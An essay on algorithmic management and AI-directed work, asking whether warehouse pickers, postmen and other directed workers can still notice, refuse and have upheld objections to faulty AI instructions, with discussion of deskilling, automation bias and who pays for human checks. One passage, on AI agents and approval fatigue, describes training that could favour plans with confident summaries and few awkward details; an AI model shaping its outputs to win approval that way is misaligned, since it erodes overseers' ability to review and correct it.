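# AI-directed work and the human ability to check AI

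## What AI-directed work is and what a human check requires

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, instruct, monitor, rate or discipline workers. It developed on platforms such as Uber, where an app does much of a supervisor's job, and employers have since brought it into warehouses, call centres, hotels and post offices. It includes AI-directed work, in which a person carries out steps that an AI system or other algorithm has chosen. AI-directed work raises safety concerns as well as labour concerns, because governments and companies rely on people to catch the mistakes of AI systems, and some of those people now take their instructions from such systems. It is not obvious that these people can still notice and refuse a faulty instruction, meaning one that would cause harm or fail its purpose if followed as given.

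In 2024 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a set of workplace case studies that included an Italian fulfilment centre. About 2,000 robots there move some 20,000 shelving units around two floors, while each picker stands at a fixed workstation. When a customer orders an item, the software sends the robot nearest to it. The robot slides under the right shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to the picker. A screen shows the item's picture, name, barcode and location, and a light shines on the bin that holds it. The picker takes the item out, scans it and puts it in a tote, which a conveyor carries to the packers.

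The software selects the item, shelf, worker and bin before the picker moves. The picker only has to reach for the item and scan it, but may notice problems along the way, such as a crushed box or an object that does not match its picture.

The postmen at a small Italian mail centre in the same study have more discretion than the picker, meaning more freedom to decide how, or whether, to carry out a task. They used to sort the mail by delivery area and plan their own routes, so they had to know the streets and house numbers well. Now scanning an item takes care of the sorting, and software draws up an itinerary that the postmen print unchanged. They can add a stop if the system has failed to register an item, and they may leave the suggested route once they are on the road. Both jobs are AI-directed, but a postman who sees that the route is silly can take a different one, while the picker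 would presumably have to stop and call somebody over.

### From advice to command

Software can manage people closely without directing how they do the work. *The impact of AI on the nature and quality of jobs*, a 2022 paper by Nurski and Hoffmann of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, divides algorithmic management by function. Work-method instructions cover how to do a task. Scheduling covers who works when, in what order and at what pace. Surveillance, evaluation and discipline form one category because they all push workers to comply. The last category is coordination between tasks that different people hold. Nurski and Hoffmann separate method from timing because control over each affects workers differently.

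The separation matters for checking too. Nurski and Hoffmann describe a hotel where a system assigned rooms to housekeepers as guests checked out, which sent them back and forth between floors with heavy equipment. The housekeepers lost their say over the order of the rooms, but they still knew how to clean one and could see that the order was bad. By contrast, in a warehouse with "chaotic storage", goods sit in no apparent order and only the database holds their locations. Pickers depend on the device to find anything, and they never learn the stock well enough to notice an odd instruction.

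One system often does several of these jobs. In an Indian warehouse that the Joint Research Centre studied, the handheld device that directs each pick also tracks the picker's productivity against a minimum.

AI-assisted work, in which a person decides what to do and uses AI for advice or for part of the task, lies on the same scale as AI-directed work. Nurski and Hoffmann's examples cover most of this scale. Anaesthetists wore smart glasses that displayed a patient's vital signs, and interpreted the numbers themselves. London bus drivers got live feedback on their speed and braking, which they found useful, though it narrowed their discretion somewhat. Call-centre software that detects emotion in speech gives agents feedback in the form of orders, such as to talk more slowly or say something empathetic. Voice-directed picking systems instruct workers at each step of the job. A British study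 cited by the Joint Research Centre describes a case at the far end of the scale, in which an app gave delivery workers a GPS route that they could not swap for another map and withheld their pay if they logged off before finishing their deliveries.

A tool's place on this scale depends more on what happens to a worker who ignores it than on the technology or the wording on the screen. Amazon, for instance, has been developing glasses for delivery drivers that identify the right package in the van, show turn-by-turn walking directions to the door and guide the wearer around hazards. The company presents the glasses as a help, but whether they assist or direct depends on what happens to a driver who walks another way. The distinction matters because most of the research on skill loss is about people whom AI advises, and its findings do not necessarily apply to people whom AI commands.

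### How common it is

Estimates of how common AI-directed work is depend on what is counted and who is asked. The highest figures come from a survey of employers by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu reported in 2025. More than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries responded. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the figure for Japan was 40%. But the survey covered fifteen kinds of tool, including software that only records working time, and the tools did not have to use AI. It also counted firms, so an office that logs its staff's hours counts as much towards the 79% as a warehouse that directs every step of its workers' tasks.

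Surveys of workers give much lower numbers. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) draws on telephone interviews with 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. The newest official figures are in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, which Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, published in October 2026 based on a 2024 survey.

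| What the software does | Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues: EU workers, 2024–25 | Eurofound: EU employees, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets working hours or shifts | 24% | 10% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% | 18% |
| Gives instructions the worker must follow | 10% | – |
| Sets the speed of work | 5% | – |
| Monitors performance | – | 19% |
| Ranks workers against colleagues | 12% | – |

(A dash means that there is no directly comparable figure.)

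The two surveys have similar results for tasks but very different results for hours. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. Eurofound asked whether a computer program determines working hours, while Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues asked whether a digital device automatically allocates people their shifts. Someone whose manager draws up the roster and sends it out through an app could easily answer yes to the second question.

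For AI-directed work in the strict sense, the relevant figure is the 10% of workers who must follow automated instructions to complete their work, rather than the four firms in five. The share ranges from 3% in Austria to 18% in Poland. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also found that around 7% of EU workers combine algorithmic direction with physical monitoring, such as cameras or vehicle tracking, mostly in sectors like mining, transport and logistics. The 10% could be an undercount, since workers do not always recognise such systems, a difficulty the Joint Research Centre met in its own interviews.

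Even when software issues the instruction, a manager is usually involved. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), found that most current systems assist human managers and do not fully automate their decisions. A worker who objects may therefore have a manager to object to.

### The three steps of a check

A human check, as the term will be used from here on, takes more than a sharp eye. The worker has to notice the faulty instruction, then refuse or report it, and then the objection has to take effect. The chance that a check stops a given faulty instruction is the product of the three:

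P(stopped) = P(notice) × P(refuse, given notice) × P(upheld, given refusal)

Suppose, using invented figures, that workers notice 60% of faulty instructions, refuse half of those they notice, and have half of their refusals upheld. Then P(stopped) = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so workers stop 15 of every 100 faulty instructions.

Suppose the employer can improve only one step. Better training that raises noticing to 0.9 gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. A rule that protects people who object, and so raises refusal to 0.9, gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. Raising refusal helps more because it started lower. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the total by 1.8, while going from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies it by only 1.5. The total also cannot exceed the rate at the weakest step. If supervisors uphold only half of all refusals, workers who notice and refuse every fault still stop no more than half of the faults.

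The formula covers only faulty instructions. It leaves out the harm done by refusing sound ones, so a worker who refused every instruction would score very well on it, even though the warehouse would stop running. The multiplication holds whether or not the steps influence one another, but the worked example changed one step while holding the others fixed, which may not be possible in a real workplace.

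There is some evidence that they do not. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on responsibility for a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are self-reports, and a person can feel ignorant without missing anything. Still, the result suggests that taking away people's power to refuse could also make them notice less. If so, strengthening that power would also make them notice more. If upholding 90% of refusals instead of 50% also raised noticing from 0.6 to 0.7 (invented figures again), the total would rise from 0.15 to 0.315, compared with 0.27 from the change in upholding alone.

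### What each step depends on

The best-known account of what makes human oversight effective is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists with the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act in mind. It sets four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively, and holds that meeting all four is enough. The conditions are causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change the outcome, for example with a stop button that works. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and follow through, which exhaustion or boredom can destroy. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the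 risk. On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus the right intentions.

The conditions roughly match the three steps. Noticing depends on epistemic access and on the part of self-control that keeps attention on the job. Refusing takes self-control and fitting intentions, and both can weaken when refusing is burdensome. Sterz and colleagues point out that people may let a bad output stand if they know they must file a report after every override (a decision to act against the software's output). Whether anyone upholds the refusal depends on causal power. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where a person only seems to have influence, for example because the stop button is broken or the workplace routinely disregards what the person does. This might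 happen when nobody is accountable for a decision, since an objection then has little effect. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers whose firms use algorithmic management reported that it was unclear who was accountable when a decision went wrong.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, mostly harms the first step. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of the output being used "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias is especially likely when a system works well. After the light has fallen on the right bin ten thousand times, a picker can quite rationally stop reading the label, but will then miss an error on the next pick. Time pressure adds to the difficulty because a few seconds may be too short to understand a problem, let alone act on it.

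Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions because they see it as a means of meeting the conditions, not as a further one. For example, a physician who knows a disease well has better epistemic access to a wrong diagnosis. This view seems right, and it implies that a loss of skill weakens the check on directed work only to the extent that noticing or refusing depended on that skill. A picker needs very little skill to see that a box is crushed, while a postman needs a lot to see that a route is bad before driving it.

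A larger difficulty is that these accounts are not about directed workers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to appoint and train people. They add that intervening requires both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the control to carry it out, and they warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Nobody appointed the picker to oversee anything, so these conditions apply to directed workers only by extension, and such workers will often be worse placed than a trained overseer to meet each one.

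Four views of AI-directed work differ mainly on where the human check fails. The oldest, which goes back to the labour theorist Harry Braverman and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is that people who no longer decide how to do a job lose the skill to do it, and with it the ability to see that an instruction is wrong. A second view is that skill survives direction or changes form, because somebody still has to handle the cases the software doesn't cover. A third is that workers see the faults well enough but have lost the power to refuse. The fourth is that people or safeguards outside the chain of instruction should check AI, rather than the workers it directs, however skilled those workers are.

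## The view that direction removes skill and the check with it

The fear that detailed instructions destroy skill is much older than AI. Its best-known statement is Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, a 1974 Marxist history of how managers took over decisions that workers used to make. Braverman begins with a tinsmith who has a large order for funnels. He draws a pattern, marks out the whole batch, cuts it all, then rolls it all, which is faster than making the funnels one at a time. He still does every step and knows what each one is for. An employer can go further and give each step to a different person, so that no worker makes a whole funnel.

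Giving the steps to different people also saves money, for a reason that the mathematician Charles Babbage spelled out in 1832. If one person does the whole job, the employer has to pay for someone who can manage the hardest step, even during the hours spent on easy ones. If the steps go to different people, the employer can buy only as much skill as each step needs. In the English pin trade of Babbage's day, a workforce made up entirely of all-round craftsmen would have more than doubled the labour cost, even if they worked no slower. Braverman calls this the Babbage principle, and finds it again in an American meatpacking line with over thirty specialties and twenty rates of pay. The men on 50 cents an hour used their knives only on the most delicate parts of the hide, or split backbones, while a 20-cent man pulled off tails. (Babbage also designed an early calculating machine, the Difference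 Engine, and Foster (2024), in *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI*, traces the present worry about intelligent machines displacing labour back to it.)

The Babbage principle explains why a worker sees only one step. Braverman turns to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", to explain how the worker loses control over that step. Taylor had trained as a machinist and knew how much a machinist decides. He counted twelve variables in cutting metal on a lathe, such as the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. From 1880 he spent 26 years on between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, and used the results to make a slide rule that gave the best combination for each job. His machinists then had to use those settings instead of their own judgement. A warehouse device today uses different hardware but works in much the same way,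 since a procedure picks the settings and a person carries them out.

Braverman draws three principles from Taylor's writings. Managers gather what the workers know and turn it into rules. They move planning from the workshop to an office. They use their monopoly on that knowledge to specify each task in advance, including the method and the time allowed. Braverman calls the second principle the separation of conception from execution, in which one group works out what to do and why, and another does it.

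Checking and inspection moved to the office too. Braverman writes that production then went on "more or less blindly", even for the lower ranks of supervisors. A worker who suspects an instruction is wrong may therefore have to report it to someone who understands it no better. Taylor wanted his foremen to insist that workers follow the instruction cards to the letter. Before he set out to raise output at the Midvale Steel Works, he also made the company promise to take his word against that of any 20 or 50 men in the shop. The promise protected him against machinists who broke their own machines on purpose to prove that he was overloading them, but it also meant that the company would not uphold a true objection.

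The clearest link between craft and checking comes from a union editorial in the *International Molders Journal*, which Braverman quotes with approval. According to the editorial, craftsmanship lies less in manual skill than in the knowledge that lets a worker "understand and overcome the constantly arising difficulties" from variations in tools, materials and conditions. A worker needs this knowledge to see that an instruction card, written the day before for normal conditions, is wrong for a particular batch of metal, but the card system was meant to make such knowledge unnecessary.

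Taylor replied that everybody moved up under his system, because a labourer could do much of a machinist's work and the machinist could become a foreman or planner. Braverman answers that such promotions happened in fast-growing industries and hid a long decline in skill. Many of the new workers came from farms, had never known the older way of working and accepted the job as it was. Critics dispute the decline, but the argument that direction removes the check doesn't depend on it. That argument requires only that the person following the instruction doesn't understand the wider work, which can be true even if the engineers know more than any craftsman ever did.

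### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) reaches a similar conclusion without the politics. It discusses chemical plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the system and take over if it failed. When experienced operators control a plant by hand, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly to its new level, whereas a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades with disuse, so an operator who has spent years watching may in effect be a beginner again. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong and they need more skill than usual.

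Knowledge of the process fades as well. People recall quickly only what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, so they mostly don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". This is skill non-formation, in which newcomers don't acquire a skill because their work never requires it. The more familiar term, deskilling, covers workers who lose a skill they had and jobs that employers redesign to need less of it. Calling a supervisor solves neither problem, because a supervisor who hasn't practised can't take over.

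Bainbridge's operators mostly sit and watch, while directed workers are busy all day, so some of her points apply less well to them. Nobody can effectively monitor a display where hardly anything happens for more than about half an hour, but a picker handles one item after another. Pickers also keep using their manual skill, and choosing is the only part they don't practise. Bainbridge adds that people who control a plant by hand notice odd behaviour in the readings their task makes them look at, though they may miss changes elsewhere. If the same is true of pickers, they should notice a wrong item much more readily than a strange pattern in the orders.

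One short passage does deal with computers that instruct people. Bainbridge thinks it makes no sense to use an operator only as a "transducer", a part that turns a signal into a movement, because the computer could drive a more reliable part instead. (Employers do use people this way, presumably because a machine that can pick up every kind of product is still expensive.) Even people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and less fluently than those who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow procedures and then count on them for the intelligence that the procedures lack.

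If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, no amount of practice will let people check those decisions one by one as they come. Bainbridge says they can only judge whether a decision is broadly acceptable. This limit seems less serious for directed work than it sounds, because a postman who knows the local bridges can see that an itinerary crosses one that closed last week, even if he can't confirm that the itinerary is the shortest of thousands.

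Turnover can remove such knowledge even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose everybody learned the job before the software arrived, a share q of the staff leaves each year, and their replacements only work under direction. After t years, the share of the original workers who remain is (1 − q)^t. Half of them have left after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − q) years.

| Staff leaving each year | Half the trained workers gone after | Trained share left after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
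|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 25% | 2.4 years | 42% | 24% | 6% |
| 50% | 1 year | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

In the earlier invented example, workers noticed 60% of faulty instructions and stopped 15%. Suppose those workers were trained, newcomers notice only 20%, and nothing else changes. If newcomers replace a share q of the staff each year, the average rate of noticing after t years is 0.2 + 0.4 × (1 − q)^t. After three years, a workplace that loses a tenth of its staff each year stops about 12% of faulty instructions, and one that loses half stops about 6%.

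The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. In many workplaces recent hires leave soonest, so experienced workers stay longer than the table suggests. A team may also need only one trained worker. At 50% turnover, a random team of eight still has a two-in-three chance of including one after three years (1 − 0.875^8 ≈ 0.66), though only about a 22% chance after five. Having one trained colleague helps postmen who talk to one another in the mornings more than it helps a picker alone at a fixed workstation.

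This makes early evidence about a new system hard to trust. A trial in the first year tests people who learned the job before the system was introduced, so it will show that they can still check the AI's work. Even a study that follows the same workers for a decade would miss the problem, because they could all keep the skills they started with.

### From overseeing an AI to obeying one

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) updates Bainbridge's argument for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own while a person supervises. Its slogan is that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. It also keeps asking for permission to continue, and users eventually stop looking closely at what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Because the agent does the work, users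 spend less time gathering evidence and reasoning for themselves. Their skills decay, and newcomers to a task may never build them. Users also lose situation awareness, the grasp of what is going on and what it means.

The last step in the argument is that poor review can also affect the AI itself. Developers often train and evaluate systems on signals from users, including their approvals. If tired users approve plans with little scrutiny, training can favour plans that are easy to approve, with confident summaries and few awkward details. This makes careful review even harder.

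*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and its evidence comes mostly from people who use AI as an assistant, such as essay writers and programmers. Its claims about disuse also apply to workers directed by AI, and may be stronger for them. An overseer has a duty to judge each step, and judging is practice, whereas a directed worker can work a whole shift without judging anything. The paper's point about novices applies best, because it doesn't depend on how attentive anyone is.

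Situation awareness is a more mixed case. Both the overseer of an agent and the directed worker can lose track of what the plan is for, the overseer because they have far too much information about it and the worker because they have almost none beyond the next step. But the directed worker is on site and may notice things that logs don't record, such as a wet floor.

Approval fatigue hardly carries over to directed work, because nobody asks a picker to approve anything. But without that step, workers lose a built-in chance to refuse. An overseer has to click before the agent goes on and could still say no, however mindless the clicking becomes. A directed worker has to interrupt the job to object. The training loop could carry over in an altered form. If a system counts every completed task as a success, a faulty instruction that somebody obeyed goes into the data as a good one. Whether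 this happens depends on how the developer uses the records.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to follow as they happen. Another reason to doubt that directed workers will adapt is that they seldom see how their work turns out. A picker who puts the wrong item in a tote won't be there when the customer opens the parcel. Bainbridge's point that people learn a process through feedback suggests that years of experience under direction may teach workers little about which instructions to distrust.

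### Who pays for the check

Employers could maintain workers' skills so that they can still check the AI, either by training them beyond what its instructions demand or by having them practise unaided. The economic argument is that few employers will find this worth the money. For a long time, employers paid for skill because they could not make the product without it, and the ability to catch errors came with it at no extra cost.

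Suppose, using invented figures, that a skilled worker costs $8,000 a year more than an unskilled one. The skill adds $10,000 to output. The worker also catches errors that would have cost the employer $3,000 and other people, such as customers, another $7,000. The employer gets $13,000 for $8,000 and hires the skilled worker. Then software takes over the decisions, and an unskilled worker produces just as much. The skill is now worth only $3,000 to the employer, who stops paying for it, although it would still prevent $10,000 in losses overall. If the employer had to cover all of those losses, it would go on hiring skilled workers.

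Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a similar argument for the economy as a whole. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much more slowly. Firms therefore find it profitable to use unverified work, since they keep the gains while much of the risk falls on others. The supply of people who can verify work also shrinks, because experts turn their know-how into training data for their replacements, much as Taylor's machinists supplied the knowledge for his rules, and automation removes the junior jobs in which future experts would have learned. Their argument concerns AI that does the work itself. When AI directs human workers instead, the junior jobs may all survive but no longer teach people much.

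Even an employer who wants skilled checkers may hesitate to train them, because a rival can hire them away afterwards. The economist Gary Becker identified this problem decades ago. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains how the professions got around it. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour while paying a modest salary, so the associate's routine work covers the cost of training. Garicano's co-author Luis Rayo described the bargain to Kellogg Insight (2026) as one in which a master trains an apprentice and in return pays less than the apprentice's work is worth. Once AI reviews the contracts, the apprentice has little work to offer in exchange for training.

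Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when such apprenticeships survive. They divide the value of what a fully trained person produces with AI by the value of what AI produces alone. If this ratio is above e, about 2.72, apprenticeships are sure to be at least as profitable as they were before AI. Below that, training gets shorter and may collapse altogether. For example, if a trained lawyer with AI produces $300,000 of work a year and the AI alone produces $100,000, the ratio is 3 and the apprenticeship is safe. If the AI's output alone rises to $150,000 and the lawyer's output with AI stays the same, the ratio falls to 2 and the apprenticeship is no longer safe. (In a later version, Garicano and Rayo compare the graduate with a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI.) The model is about professions, but a similar ratio looks low for directed work.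 A picker follows the same light after ten years in the job as after a week. If experience adds little to output, an employer has little reason to build it up, even if it would make workers much better at spotting faults.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that automation can damage learning even when no entry-level jobs disappear. In his model, people are novices first and experts later, and each novice ends up with the skill of the expert they worked for. Each expert who produces needs N units of routine work. Machines do I of these units, and the expert hires N − I novices to do the rest. There are as many novices as experts and every novice finds a place, so the share of experts who train novices is 1/(N − I). If N is 10 and I rises from 4 to 6, each of these experts hires four novices instead of six, and the share of experts who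 train novices rises from a sixth to a quarter. The added experts are less skilled than those who were already training novices, so more novices learn from less skilled experts.

Automation raises output immediately, but growth can slow later because the best methods spread less widely. The best experts have no reason to prevent this, because novices can't pay to work with them. Wages cannot fall below zero, and nobody lends against skills a person hasn't learned yet. Ide also describes the opposite case, in which automation frees so much of the experts' time that the best of them run more projects and train more novices, but he thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first case better. The skills at risk include some needed to check AI, since he counts spotting anomalies that standard procedures miss as part of an expert's judgement. His model doesn't cover direction by software,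 which might well be worse for learning because a novice who takes instructions from a device may not work alongside an expert at all.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how accurate AI advice could eliminate general knowledge. In the model, people who learn for their own purposes also add to what everybody knows. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (Stone Center, 2026), a short summary of the model, gives the example of investors, who learn how markets work while figuring out how much risk they can tolerate. Nobody pays them for what they add to general knowledge. When an AI gives accurate personal recommendations, people put less effort into learning and contribute less. As general knowledge shrinks, learning becomes less worthwhile for everyone else, and they cut back too. If people reduce their effort readily enough and the AI is accurate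 enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though everyone still gets good personal advice. People can therefore be better off in the long run with a moderately accurate AI than with a very accurate one.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical cohorts that never overlap. It therefore omits older people who pass on what they know, which is serious when the question is how fast knowledge disappears. The model also concerns advice, and people in it choose how much effort to make, whereas under direction the employer has largely made that choice. The idea of knowledge as an unpaid by-product of work does still apply under direction. Postmen who planned their own routes learned the streets as they went, and a new colleague could ask them.

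AI developers have no obvious reason to pay to preserve people's ability to check AI either. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) see no apparent economic incentive for them to address deskilling and other threats to users' thinking. The two also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for work on various risks. Of roughly 18,000 papers from 2025, ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none dealt with deskilling. A keyword search misses work that uses other words, but ten papers is still a very small share.

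If the economic argument is right, the human check on AI should disappear first where errors cost the employer little, as in warehouses, parcel delivery and call centres, even if some of those errors cost other people a lot. It should last longest in workplaces such as cockpits and chemical plants, where one missed fault can ruin a company that cut spending on training.

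## The view that skill survives or changes form

People who hold this view think Braverman took managers too much at their word. Taylor wanted workers who did nothing but carry out instructions, but that doesn't show he got them. In the 1980s sociologists looked in figures for the whole economy for the long decline in skill that Braverman described, and mostly failed to find it. Other researchers watched people at work and concluded that even following a detailed instruction takes a good deal of judgement.

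### The deskilling debate

Spenner (1983) pointed out in *Deciphering Prometheus* that findings about changes in skill depended on how researchers studied them. Studies of the whole workforce suggested little net change in the years before 1983, while case studies of particular sectors showed much larger changes in both directions.

Both can be right, because the average level of skill depends on how many people hold each job as well as on what each job requires. Suppose an economy has 50 machinists, whose job requires a skill level of 6, and 50 labourers, whose job requires 2, so the average is 4. Managers then simplify the machinists' job so that it requires only 4, while 20 of the labourers move into new technician jobs that require 7. The average is still (50 × 4 + 20 × 7 + 30 × 2) / 100 = 4, so researchers who looked only at the average for the whole workforce would miss the heavy deskilling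 among machinists.

Case studies can also mislead about the trade they cover. DiPrete (1988), in *The upgrading and downgrading of occupations*, objected that they tend to ignore the variety of work within an occupation, and that the line between neighbouring occupations can move. If a bank retitles its most senior clerks as managers, clerks' work becomes simpler on average even though nobody's work has changed. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, attacked the deskilling thesis more broadly and used the computerisation of office work to show weaknesses in its methods.

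Some researchers defended Braverman's side. Vallas (1990), in *The Concept of Skill*, noted that theorists tended to dismiss deskilling even though the findings were still equivocal, and defended case studies as useful despite their limits. *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation* found that jobs in the American communications industry became more skilled between 1950 and 1980 and less skilled after that. Kunst (2020), in *Deskilling among Manufacturing Production Workers*, used data from more than 160 countries to show that demand for skilled production workers in manufacturing has fallen worldwide since the 1950s. Most of these workers were craftsmen, and their jobs were among the few in which people with little schooling could learn a valuable skill.

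Braverman was probably wrong that work lost skill across the whole economy, but at least partly right that the crafts did. The crafts matter more for human checks on AI, because a check depends on the person who receives the instruction. A new technician in an office upstairs raises the national average skill level but won't see a wrong setting on a machinist's instruction card.

What researchers count as skill also matters. Spenner wanted them to measure the complexity of the work separately from the worker's control over it, and the National Academies' *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999) also separates the two. The hotel housekeepers, for example, lost control over their work, but it stayed just as complex. Complexity has more to do with whether a worker can notice a faulty instruction, and control with whether the worker can refuse it. A survey that combines them could show no change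 in skill after a big loss in one of them.

A job's formal content can also differ from what its holder knows. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, warn that managers tend to underestimate the expertise their employees' work requires. The Italian postmen's job description shrank when software took over the sorting and routing. Anyone grading the job from the new description would have recorded an immediate loss of skill, although the postmen still knew the streets. This is a good reason not to infer skill from job descriptions. But it applies only to postmen who already knew the streets, and the description may become accurate as they retire.

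### New information to reason with

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard, spent years in factories and offices that were moving from manual to computerised work. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she argued that computers automate work, as industrial machinery always had, by replacing people with something that does the same job more reliably. She argued that they also "informate" it, her word for turning activities and events into information. According to her website, this reveals parts of an organisation's work that had been partly or completely hidden. On this account, people who no longer do the work by hand can still become skilled at it by learning to read and question the data.

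Zuboff's paper mills show how skill might change form. Operators judged the pulp by feel and smell until a control system turned the process into figures on a screen. Burton-Jones recounts in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* that many workers felt at first that they could no longer see or touch their work, and they distrusted the figures. They had to learn what each number stood for before they could reason from it. Some then used the data to work out trends and underlying causes. Zuboff calls this ability "intellective skill". It may even be better for checking, since an operator who relies on smell can only judge the vat in front of him.

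Not everyone in Zuboff's study gained the new skill. Clerks' offices became much more computerised, but their work required no more thinking, because managers and designers had chosen to automate. A banking professional recalled that "with the manual systems, we had a smell for errors", and thought that people with that sense were disappearing. In another case, operators had plenty of data but made little use of it, and Zuboff blamed the disappointing results on what they failed to notice or try. Managers also had a reason not to encourage the skill, because workers who understand the whole process threaten a manager's authority.

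Warehouse software can log every pick, delay and scanning error. But the Italian picker sees only what is needed for the next item, and the data on workers' speed is mainly useful to managers. If the screen also showed that the last three people sent to a bin had reported the wrong product, the picker would have evidence to reason from. The employer decides what the screen shows, so Zuboff's argument shows that directed work could build a new kind of skill, but not that it usually will.

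### Why instructions need repair

Ergonomists, especially in France, have long distinguished prescribed work from actual work. Prescribed work is the task as managers specify it, and actual work is what people do to get it done. The two differ because managers cannot foresee every situation workers will face. Workers in a dispute sometimes exploit this by "working to rule", which means slowing work down by following every rule to the letter.

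Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, studied the gap in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She filmed pairs of people using a complicated photocopier for the first time, with a computerised guide that displayed each step. The guide compared their actions with a plan for the job, but it could detect only a few actions, such as pressing a button, and had no access to their conversation. If they misunderstood a step but happened to do something that fitted the plan, the guide moved on, and they could go a long way wrong before anyone realised. Suchman concluded that people use plans as resources for working out what to do, but that plans do not determine their actions. For example, a canoeist may plan a route down some rapids but still has to respond to the current.

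Her study is closer to directed work than most research on AI advice because the users were following instructions step by step, though they could ignore the guide without losing pay. The study supports the view that following instructions takes constant interpretation. But the users who went astray were interpreting too, and they did not notice for a while that anything was wrong.

An invented example shows what repair involves. A packer's screen has an instruction to put a bottle of bleach and a paperback in a box 30 cm long, 20 cm wide and 15 cm high. The database lists the bottle as 14 cm tall, but the supplier has since added a spray head that makes it 19 cm. The bottle would fit on its side, but it might leak on the book. The packer could use a taller box, if the system accepts one, or ask to send the bottle separately. To choose well, the packer has to know that the aim is to get both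 items to the customer undamaged without wasting cardboard, and the screen doesn't show that aim. A packer might make several such repairs in a shift, and packers at the Chinese company Alibaba do depart from an algorithm's packing instructions.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue for the same conclusion on philosophical grounds. They write mainly about soldiers who use AI systems whose workings nobody can inspect. Such a system may correctly identify an enemy fighter but miss a moral reason not to shoot. They think rules can't capture a person's sense of such reasons, because if they could, engineers would probably have built those rules into the system already.

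That argument suggests that people still have some judgement to exercise today, but it can't guarantee that they will keep it. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs*, an older study of computers in a bank, listed steering a vehicle through traffic among the everyday tasks that nobody could yet describe in a computer program, but driverless taxis now do it routinely. Wood and Rebera also have in mind people with the authority to decide whether to act on what the system produces, and a packer may not have that authority.

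### Prompting, evaluating and editing

Crowston and Bolici, who study information systems, try to work out when AI makes a job require more skill and when it makes it require less. In their model, a person gives the system an input, such as a prompt to a chatbot, then evaluates the output and accepts it, edits it or tries again. Expertise can make a difference at each step. If the input is fixed, and the output is easy to judge and needs little editing, an expert has no way to use that expertise and a novice does almost as well. Crowston and Bolici call this levelling and treat it as deskilling. If the output is hard to judge or needs a lot of editing, AI may help experts more than novices.

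Crowston and Bolici classify twelve studies. Seven point to deskilling, although the evidence for it was weak in the two on the programming assistant Copilot. Skill kept its value in four others, and one showed upskilling.

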